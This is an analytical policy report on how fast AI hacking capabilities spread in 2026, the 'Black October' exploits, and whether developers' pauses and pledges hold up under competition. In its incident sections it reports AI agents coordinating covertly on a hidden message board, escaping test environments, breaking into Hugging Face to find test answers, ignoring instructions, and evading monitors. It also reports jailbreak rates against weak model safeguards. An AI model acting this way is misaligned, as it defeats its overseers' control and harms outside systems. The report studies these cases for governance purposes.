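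The five changes he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software. A government that can seize smuggled chips still cannot make researchers forget a better algorithm. Even deleting a model might not reassure other states, because developers routinely save many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone.

Several of these changes make one another worse. Suppose inspectors ignore any site with 16 chips or fewer, and the compute needed for each ability falls threefold a year. Inspectors would have to lower the limit to five chips after one year and one chip after two to keep the same abilities out of reach of unmonitored sites. After three years, even a single chip would be too many. If thousands of untracked chips were in circulation by then, a lower limit would be very hard to enforce.

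Governments would get no obvious sign that they had waited too long, Barnett argues, because nobody can say how many untracked chips are too many, predict a model's abilities before training it, or tell whether an AI system could develop a dangerous successor by itself. He concludes that governments should act early by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, developing monitoring technology, requiring developers to report dangerous abilities, and starting talks between the United States and China.

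This is a good argument for measures that are useful anyway, such as stopping smugglers and finding out what models can do. It is a weaker argument for expensive measures, because if nobody knows where the point of no return is, it may already have passed, and spending money to avoid it would achieve nothing. One of Barnett's proposals, steering small buyers towards renting chips instead of owning them, would also give large cloud companies more power.

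Barnett also sets a high standard. He wants governments to be able to stop dangerous training everywhere, with strong assurance that nobody is cheating. He accepts that his measures matter less to governments content with lower assurance. A government that only wants to delay the spread of a capability by a year or two could keep the ability to do so for longer than it could keep the ability to stop dangerous training everywhere.

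### How long a lag each answer needs

The measured lag is long enough for some of the five answers and much too short for others. The table uses the hypothetical examples from earlier sections.

| Answer | What it needs | How that compares with present estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | Dangerous training stays beyond the reach of small hidden sites for as long as the treaty lasts | At a threefold yearly gain, a 16-chip site could do today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year's work after less than six years |
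| Chip controls and threats | A lead long enough to spend on safety, or to find and sabotage a rival's project | A developer working 20% slower than its rival would use up a four-month lead in 20 months |
| National laws | More time than officials need to test a model and act | A few months may be enough under an existing law, but not for passing a new one |
| Self-restraint | A lead longer than the delay that caution causes | A company four months ahead would lose its lead by pausing for six |
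| Defence and adaptation | More time than defenders need to find and install repairs | With a four-month lag, 84% of vulnerable hospitals would still be exposed, and with seven months, 65% |

A treaty has to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for by far the longest time. For its limit of 16 unmonitored chips to block, for ten years, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, training efficiency would have to grow by a factor of less than about 1.9 a year. Almost every estimate of recent progress is higher. Unless progress slows without them, the draft treaty's unpopular limits on research are therefore essential.

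Chip controls look better than they do in the table if the lead over Chinese developers is closer to the six to 12 months Amodei gives than to the lag of open-weight models. The open-weight lag matters more to defenders because it determines when criminals get a capability.

A short lag limits what one company's self-restraint can achieve. A leading company can delay a release by a month or two to test a model or warn hospitals, but it cannot withhold a capability from the world for years if others can reproduce it.

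The lag also depends on whether companies keep publishing the strongest open models. If they all stopped, and nobody leaked or stole the weights, a small group would have to train its own model. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, a single eight-chip server could reproduce a 10²⁶ FLOP model in a year of training after about six years of such gains. With tenfold yearly gains, the wait would be about three years. Both are far longer than the current lag of a few months, but every company able to publish such a model would have to hold back.

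## What happened when hacking capability spread in 2026

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on what unrestricted actors do with a capability once they have it. The best evidence so far comes from hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld from the public a model with unusual hacking skills, and about five months later anyone could download a model that nearly matched it.

### A restricted release and a public one

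On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first AI model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Such an attack starts with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner never intended. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of the flaw.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and gave it to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. That figure doesn't measure how many were repaired, and defenders might have found some of them anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)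 notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that a security company, Aisle, claimed to outperform it in several tests.

Criminals were interested in AI hacking but not yet very good at it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed using GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it in June. Jason Baker, a security consultant, said much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen in real attacks was poor, and most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

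In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

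Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's claim that GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and its offer to scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or altered the model once the weights were public.

### What the testers found

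| Tester and date | Test | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | Finding known vulnerabilities | 84.5% | Higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| CAISI, 17 September | Hacking ability overall | Best open-weight model so far | About four months behind leading US models |
| Anthropic, 29 September | 410 attempts to build a working attack on part of the Chrome browser | 50 successes (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 (14%) |
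| Anthropic, 29 September | 100 tasks that involved taking full control of a program | 4% | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| Irregular, October | 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 completed at least once | Leading closed models: 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests |

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts its own hacking models, so it benefits if an unrestricted rival looks dangerous. Z.ai benefits if its product looks strong. CAISI has no product to sell, but it belongs to a government competing with China.

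The results are nonetheless fairly consistent. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the totals behind Anthropic's percentages. The difference is six successes in 410 attempts, which could easily be chance. Mythos dates from April, so a model that matches it in August is about four months behind, in line with CAISI's estimate. Epoch AI estimates a longer gap of six to seven months, based on an index of hacking ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

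Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on simulated network attacks that drew on real incidents, a harder task than building a single exploit. The model had to choose a route through the network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when one failed (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). It did much worse than the best closed models, although the tests were not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Completing a scenario "at least once" is also a generous standard, because although an attacker can try again, each failure on a real network may alert the defenders.

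In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had apparently seen much of the original code in training, and recalling it contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Such tests can therefore exaggerate a model's ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software. But recall cannot fully explain GLM-5.3's ability, because Anthropic's researchers also used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the software that controls wireless and graphics hardware.

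Everyone who tested GLM-5.3's safeguards found them weak. The model refused none of Irregular's offensive hacking tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, while the same methods failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

### Black October

Five major security problems became public between 16 and 23 October 2026, and people in the industry began to call the month "Black October". The most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password.

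Defenders used AI to find the PHP2Shell flaws. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, researchers at Calif built working attacks in early August with help from OpenAI's models and a good deal of human expertise. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the flaws independently with AI tools. Other researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit.

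Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that details of the attack leaked before the fix was ready, and that volunteers had to do much of the repair work in a hurry. The PHP project published its fix on 21 October. According to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the project made no official release for PHP 8.1 or older versions, but it supplied code that experts could use to repair some of them.

Cloudflare, which filters internet traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after the announcement and eventually millions. British officials took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

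### The documented damage

The number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of harm, because one person can easily send the same malicious request to a huge number of servers. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, tracks what attackers had achieved by early November.

| Problem | Fixed or contained | Publicly known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | Attackers took control of 24 firewalls in four countries, and of a server used to manage them |
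| Brotli, a data-compression tool used in Node.js and other software | 21 October | US officials list it as exploited, with few public details |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed software that mines cryptocurrency or relays other people's internet traffic |
| GitLab, a platform for software developers (newer flaw) | 21 October | None reported |
| GitLab (earlier flaw) | 12 October | Attempted attacks, including one aimed at Alpine Linux |
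| eMudhra, which vouches for the identity of websites | 17 October | No confirmed misuse of its eight compromised keys |

The firewalls are the most serious item, and two of them belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. A research team at Palo Alto Networks, which made the firewalls, independently verified the attackers' tools and results. Wiz, however, had seen no successful PHP2Shell attacks in its own data. Some attacks did not work. Hacktron's updated account, *October’s Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On*, reports that researchers replayed one attack on Node.js 50 times in a laboratory and that its final stage failed every time.

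Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, may have suffered a much larger loss. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that hackers were suspected of stealing billions from it. He does not tie the suspected theft to AI, and he considers crypto a poor indicator because thieves have robbed the industry throughout its history.

The known damage is thus small compared with the alarm, but the count is incomplete because victims often discover break-ins months later. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* mentions that attackers tampered with the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a program for copying files, between April and July. The tampering became part of the Black October discussion only in October. Some of October's break-ins may not become known until 2027.

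### What connects the attacks to AI

AI clearly helped defenders find PHP2Shell, and the models they used were closed, at least where the maker is known. Much of the alarm in October therefore came from defenders finding old flaws faster than volunteers could repair them. The number of published vulnerabilities also rose steeply, but that number doesn't measure attacks.

The evidence that attackers used AI is weaker. Dream Research, the company that discovered the firewall attacks, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Amazon detected one attempt on 17 October, four days before the public announcement, and could not explain how the attacker got the details so early. They may have leaked, or the attacker may have discovered them independently.

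No public evidence links GLM-5.3 to any of the damage in the table. Hacktron's experiment makes a link to PHP2Shell less likely. An exploit built for one PHP server rarely works on the next, because a server's memory layout depends on its software and settings. Hacktron asked several models to adapt the exploit to a new target. The leading closed models succeeded within hours, and all the open models it tested failed, though Hacktron expects that gap to shrink.

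In August, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can also run on a closed model, so the case is weak evidence about open weights.

The lack of a known link between GLM-5.3 and an attack is weak evidence that the model wasn't used, because a criminal who runs it on a private server leaves no record with any company. Investigators could easily attribute such an attack to an unusually skilled person.

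### An acceleration or a break

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that the danger had been exaggerated. His reasons were that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but in a way that "looks more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

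Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. They accept that defenders can use the model too.

The two claims are less opposed than they sound, because Anthropic's is about what attackers can do and Lambert's is about how much harm they cause. An attack takes more than an exploit. In Lambert's example, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. A criminal would still have to put the page online, attract victims and find something worth stealing.

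Suppose a criminal gang's campaign takes 100 days of skilled work, 30 of them spent finding a flaw and building the exploit. If AI cuts those 30 days to three, the campaign takes 73 days, and the gang can run 37% more campaigns a year. If AI also halves the remaining 70 days of work, the campaign takes 38 days, and the gang can run more than two and a half times as many as it could without AI. Irregular's tests are a better warning sign than the Chrome results because they also measure whether a model can carry out the later steps. In those tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, and the best closed models completed nearly all of theirs.

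Epoch AI's experiment was part of a study of the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines. The case for Anthropic's reading is stronger in the patch gap, because an attacker no longer has to discover the flaw. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. The smaller model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of human attention.

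Suppose that every three days, half of the browser users who still lack a security update install it. Fewer than 1% of users are still exposed to an attacker who needs three weeks to build an exploit, compared with 93% for one who needs eight hours. Faster exploit development therefore leaves far more people exposed when the attack begins, even if the software is just as secure and the repair arrives just as quickly.

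This seems to conflict with Hacktron's finding that open models could not adapt the PHP exploit. The results probably differ because millions of people run nearly identical copies of a browser, while PHP servers vary. Open models may therefore become dangerous to ordinary computer users sooner than to well-run servers.

Lambert largely stood by his argument on 30 October, after the PHP and GitLab disclosures, but said he was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive overhaul of how the industry handles software. He still thought some early warnings had gone too far, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained Mythos.

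So far the evidence favours Lambert on the amount of harm. No known attack has disabled a power grid or a national health service, and nobody has tied the documented break-ins to an open-weight model. But this evidence covers only two months, and it cannot support his claim about April, because defenders had already been using Mythos for months when GLM-5.3 appeared. If Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April, attackers would have had it before any of those 10,000 flaws had been found. The caution that Lambert thinks was unnecessary may partly explain why the harm in autumn was mild.

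### What the head start bought

Glasswing found 10,000 flaws, but nobody has published how many of them defenders had repaired by August and how many of those GLM-5.3 could have found. That comparison would settle Glasswing's value. If defenders had repaired 90% of the flaws, 1,000 would still have been left.

The October cases suggest that repair was the bottleneck. The official PHP fix came about eleven weeks after Calif's first working attacks, which used up more than half of a five-month head start. Every owner of a PHP server then had to install the fix. Plex had a fix in early August, but attackers were still breaking into Plex servers that lacked it more than two months later. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) had predicted in April that attacks on known flaws that owners had not repaired would rise.

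Five months of restricted access therefore helped organisations that could act on a warning much more than those that could not. In the earlier hypothetical hospital example, 77% of the vulnerable hospitals would still be exposed. Finding flaws faster would not reduce that share. Money for maintainers, automatic updates and support for old versions would probably have achieved more in October than another month of restricted access.

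Z.ai's two-week delay left too little time to repair much beyond its partners' own systems. The company had time to test its safeguards, but the later assessments show that they were still weak.

### Biology and systems that act for themselves

A similar head start would help defenders less against an engineered virus, because biological defences take much longer to prepare than software repairs. The model itself would also be less useful to them, because finding a software flaw is a large part of repairing it, whereas being able to design a more contagious virus would not give defenders a vaccine.

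Lambert's point that an attack needs several steps also applies to biology, and may be stronger there. A terrorist would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as a design, so a capable model might be public for a long time before anyone used it in a successful attack.

But a quiet period would be much less reassuring about biological attacks. Hackers make many small attacks, so defenders soon learn which methods work. Biological attacks would be rare, and the first one could be catastrophic. If a new model created a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack every month, there would be an 89% chance of no such attack in the first year. Someone who judged the release by its first two months, as people are now judging GLM-5.3, would almost certainly call it safe.

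A head start offers even less protection when the AI itself is the attacker. Glasswing worked because Anthropic could decide who used Mythos, and because the model did what those users wanted. Restrictions on customers did not stop the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the correct answer, even though Irregular had told it not to. This is far less serious than escaping its operators' control, and Reuters found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had independently done that. Irregular is concerned about models that combine hacking skill with a tendency to ignore restrictions, and it advises organisations to test for both before giving a model more freedom.

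A developer worried about such a system can keep it off the internet while testing it. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI began training its frontier models offline after agents tried to escape their test environments. Keeping a model offline protects outsiders during training, but the developer must eventually decide whether to connect it, and a competitor may already have connected a similar one.

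## Whether developers' restraint survives competition

A developer that fears its own system can delay it, keep it offline or leave out a dangerous skill, but its competitors may not do the same. Several developers held something back in 2026. Such decisions are stronger evidence of a developer's commitment to restraint when it gives up more to make them. A developer gives up almost nothing by signing a pledge, but loses time by pausing training and sales by cancelling a release.

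| Developer | What it held back | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by mid-August | Some training of models meant for release, for two weeks | Delay, and extra computing for monitoring |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Delay |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Delay |
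| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October | Sales of a new product |
| Moonshot AI, October | Hacking data in the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | A lower hacking score, with little visible loss elsewhere |

### Twenty-five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the first pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, but smaller ones continued. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no figures.

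OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system, which checks what agents do and how they reason, uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A company with a fixed number of chips would therefore get about 17% less of that work done. Only part of OpenAI's work needs this monitoring, but the loss continues month after month, unlike the loss from a pause, and a rival that skips monitoring avoids it.

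OpenAI stopped training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company set teams of agents to try to break out of their test environments, then repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

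The two pauses add up to 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead. If a leader lost 25 days every quarter and its rivals lost none, a four-month lead would last a little over a year. OpenAI lost less than 25 days of progress because some work continued, and it began releasing Astra in early September. The pauses show that a company will accept a delay it can absorb, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept one that made it lose the lead.

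The GPT-6.1 decision was probably more expensive. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. But businesses would hesitate to buy such a model, and OpenAI already had Astra to sell. The pauses also served OpenAI's business interests, because its own agents were attacking its computers. In July, they had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

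### Taking a skill out of an open model

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it had to take its precautions during training. The Indian Express reports that the company removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures.

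Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release the next day. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's comparison of the model with others.

| Hacking test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
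| Moonshot's internal test | 81.0 | 57.1 | 85.7 | Not given |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | Not given | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | Not given | 42.4 |

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On its internal test, Kimi scored above DeepSeek's model before filtering and below it afterward, which fits that aim. But the filtering does not keep the capability from attackers, who could use DeepSeek's model instead. Even after filtering, Kimi beat GLM-5.3, the model that had worried Anthropic in September, on all three tests.

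One reason may be that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and filtering the new data would not remove what K3 had already learned. A user with hacking data and enough hardware could also train some of the missing skill back in. The hardware is an obstacle, because even a compressed copy of the weights takes up about 1.4 terabytes.

The filtering seems to have done little harm to Moonshot's competitiveness. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, which scores models on how well they complete real users' tasks. Moonshot also reports that its model scored 65.7% on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If those results hold up, other developers could copy the method without losing many customers.

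China proposed export controls on hacking tools the week before Moonshot announced the model. Moonshot must have started filtering before the proposal, because training takes longer than a week, but it may have known the controls were coming. The case is therefore only moderate evidence of voluntary restraint.

### Promises with an exit

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its safety framework to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

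The change follows the race model, in which a leader with a close rival cannot take full precautions without risking its lead. But a company with a long lead can usually pause without losing it, so the new promise applies mainly where it is least needed. Anthropic could reply that pausing in a close race would hand the lead to somebody less careful, and that stating the condition honestly is better than making a promise it would break. It halted some of its work in August, so the weaker wording did not rule out restraint.

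Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, after finding that Astra might have reached a critical threshold. A developer that writes its own limits can loosen them when a model reaches them. OpenAI says it wants the new version to cover training as well as release, which would make it stricter, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has tightened or loosened its rules until they see the text.

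Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, so outsiders have even less to judge it by. Safeguards also differ among closed models. SaferAI could not finish its hacking tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" (instructions that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

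### How OpenAI lost control of its agents

OpenAI had a safety framework, a team working on alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend) and some of the best monitoring in the industry. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of the July break-in, shows that these helped little when nobody applied them to the right work.

In May, OpenAI was training research models that it never meant to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, and some found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May. The staff who handled an outage on that service in early July did not know what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted tests of hacking ability. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

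Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. Hundreds of the agents joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, almost eight weeks after the first warning.

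The test encouraged cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents seldom gave up. Some refused to take part in the attack, while at least one objected and then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI already had the means to catch them but had not run its monitors on these tests. It later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT could also have made attacks of this kind over 100 times less likely. OpenAI had been more careful with the models it sold than with those it was still testing, even though a model can do damage before its release.

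Anthropic had failures too, including the break-ins during its misconfigured tests. During an AISI evaluation in July, its Mythos 5 model also created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

These incidents show that awareness of the risks among a company's leaders and researchers is not enough. Somebody also has to set rules about which tests need monitoring and who can stop them. The incidents do not show that safety-conscious companies are more careless than others. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it found much of that activity by looking back for it. A developer that kept poor records and never checked would appear to have had no incidents.

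Outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer misses. In October the non-profits METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new ones, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

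### Incidents and beliefs

In 2026, AI companies mostly slowed down after something had gone wrong. If awareness alone restrains developers, they should sometimes slow down before that point. OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and the early findings about Astra, and its September pause followed another escape. Anthropic halted its tests and training environments after discovering break-ins by its own models. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 followed a failed internal test, which is a better sign because the company acted before the public had the model.

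Developers took other precautions without a known accident of their own. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, and Moonshot filtered its training data. Neither measure required the company to stop improving its models. In these few cases, belief in the danger was enough for developers to restrict access or filter data, but developers stopped training only after an incident.

Amodei's statements follow the same order. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, he asked for mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, he went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said he had been convinced by the July incident and by the speed of recent progress, as AI systems increasingly help to build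 their successors.

Prior belief in the danger may still have mattered a lot. A company that thought its agents were harmless might have fixed the security hole and kept training the same day. Nobody can check this, because no developer known for dismissing the danger has disclosed a comparable break-in. But if developers usually show restraint only after an accident, restraint works only for dangers whose first accident is survivable, as the Hugging Face break-in was and the release of an engineered virus might not be.

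### Calls to slow down together

The employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. Amodei's September essay suggested what companies could do in the meantime, without asking them to stop training. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He also warned that within six to 12 months misbehaving agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

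The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check how it trains and tests its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

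The first step is the only one a company can take alone. Anthropic committed to it, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A practice can evidently spread within a day when it demands little of a company and a rival has already adopted it publicly. Outside access also helps rivals trust one another's later promises.

The replies to the rest of the plan were weaker. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse but would not address Amodei's worry about AI speeding up its own development, because that happens inside the companies. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse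 the call.

Investors give the companies a reason to keep going. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that by the time Amodei published the essay, Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible stock market listing and Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. A chief executive preparing to sell shares takes a risk by telling investors that his company should grow its main asset more slowly, though a cynic could say that warning about a powerful product helps to sell it.

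The White House Accord came 17 days after the essay. Its six participants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, single-page document that calls for internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and board oversight. None of these measures limits how fast a company develops AI.

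The companies had yet to do most of what the Accord requires when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. The first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, which is most of a four-month capability lag. It is too early to say whether the companies will keep to the Accord, and they could keep to all of it without slowing down.

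### Why an agreed slowdown could be illegal

Suppose four companies each plan to release a new model in March, and agree to wait until September. Safety researchers gain six months, but the companies also get to sell their existing models for that time without facing a better one. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court might see the delay as an agreement to hold back a product.

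Holland & Knight warns that existing protections for joint research and production only partly cover such agreements. AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Officials responded coldly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading companies might use safety to keep newcomers out. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety but offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the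 Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

It is reasonable to be suspicious of safety agreements between developers, because a company that leads the market would profit from one that kept every company in its present place, and would call it a safety measure whether or not it believed that. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, extends the worry to shared testing, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. The newsletter also cites an argument that Project Glasswing may break the law, since only selected members get access to Mythos Preview.

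Much useful cooperation is fairly safe, however. Under a 2014 policy statement, companies can normally share technical information about cyber threats. By the same reasoning, they could probably warn one another about a flaw in a test environment or a new way for agents to escape monitoring. The statement does not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Regulators withdrew their wider guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

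Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. That is true of monitoring, testing and short pauses, all of which companies carried out alone in 2026. It is much less true of a pause longer than a company's lead, because the company would need assurance that its rivals would stop too, and competition law makes that assurance risky to give. A statute that imposed the same delay on all companies would avoid this problem, since they would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with one another, but it would not cover developers outside its jurisdiction.

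### Whether rivals follow

Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", depends on other companies copying it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. He also describes one way that good practice spreads. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the policy.

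This is plausible, because scarce researchers have power over their employers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever policy they think it wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safeguards, and he considers even its best safeguards inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

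Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The blogger agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up, but says it doesn't always. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay and during OpenAI's second pause, is an example that is hard to judge. Anthropic had presumably finished most of the training before then, and nobody had agreed to stop releasing models. But it had asked for a slower race, and it did not wait for OpenAI.

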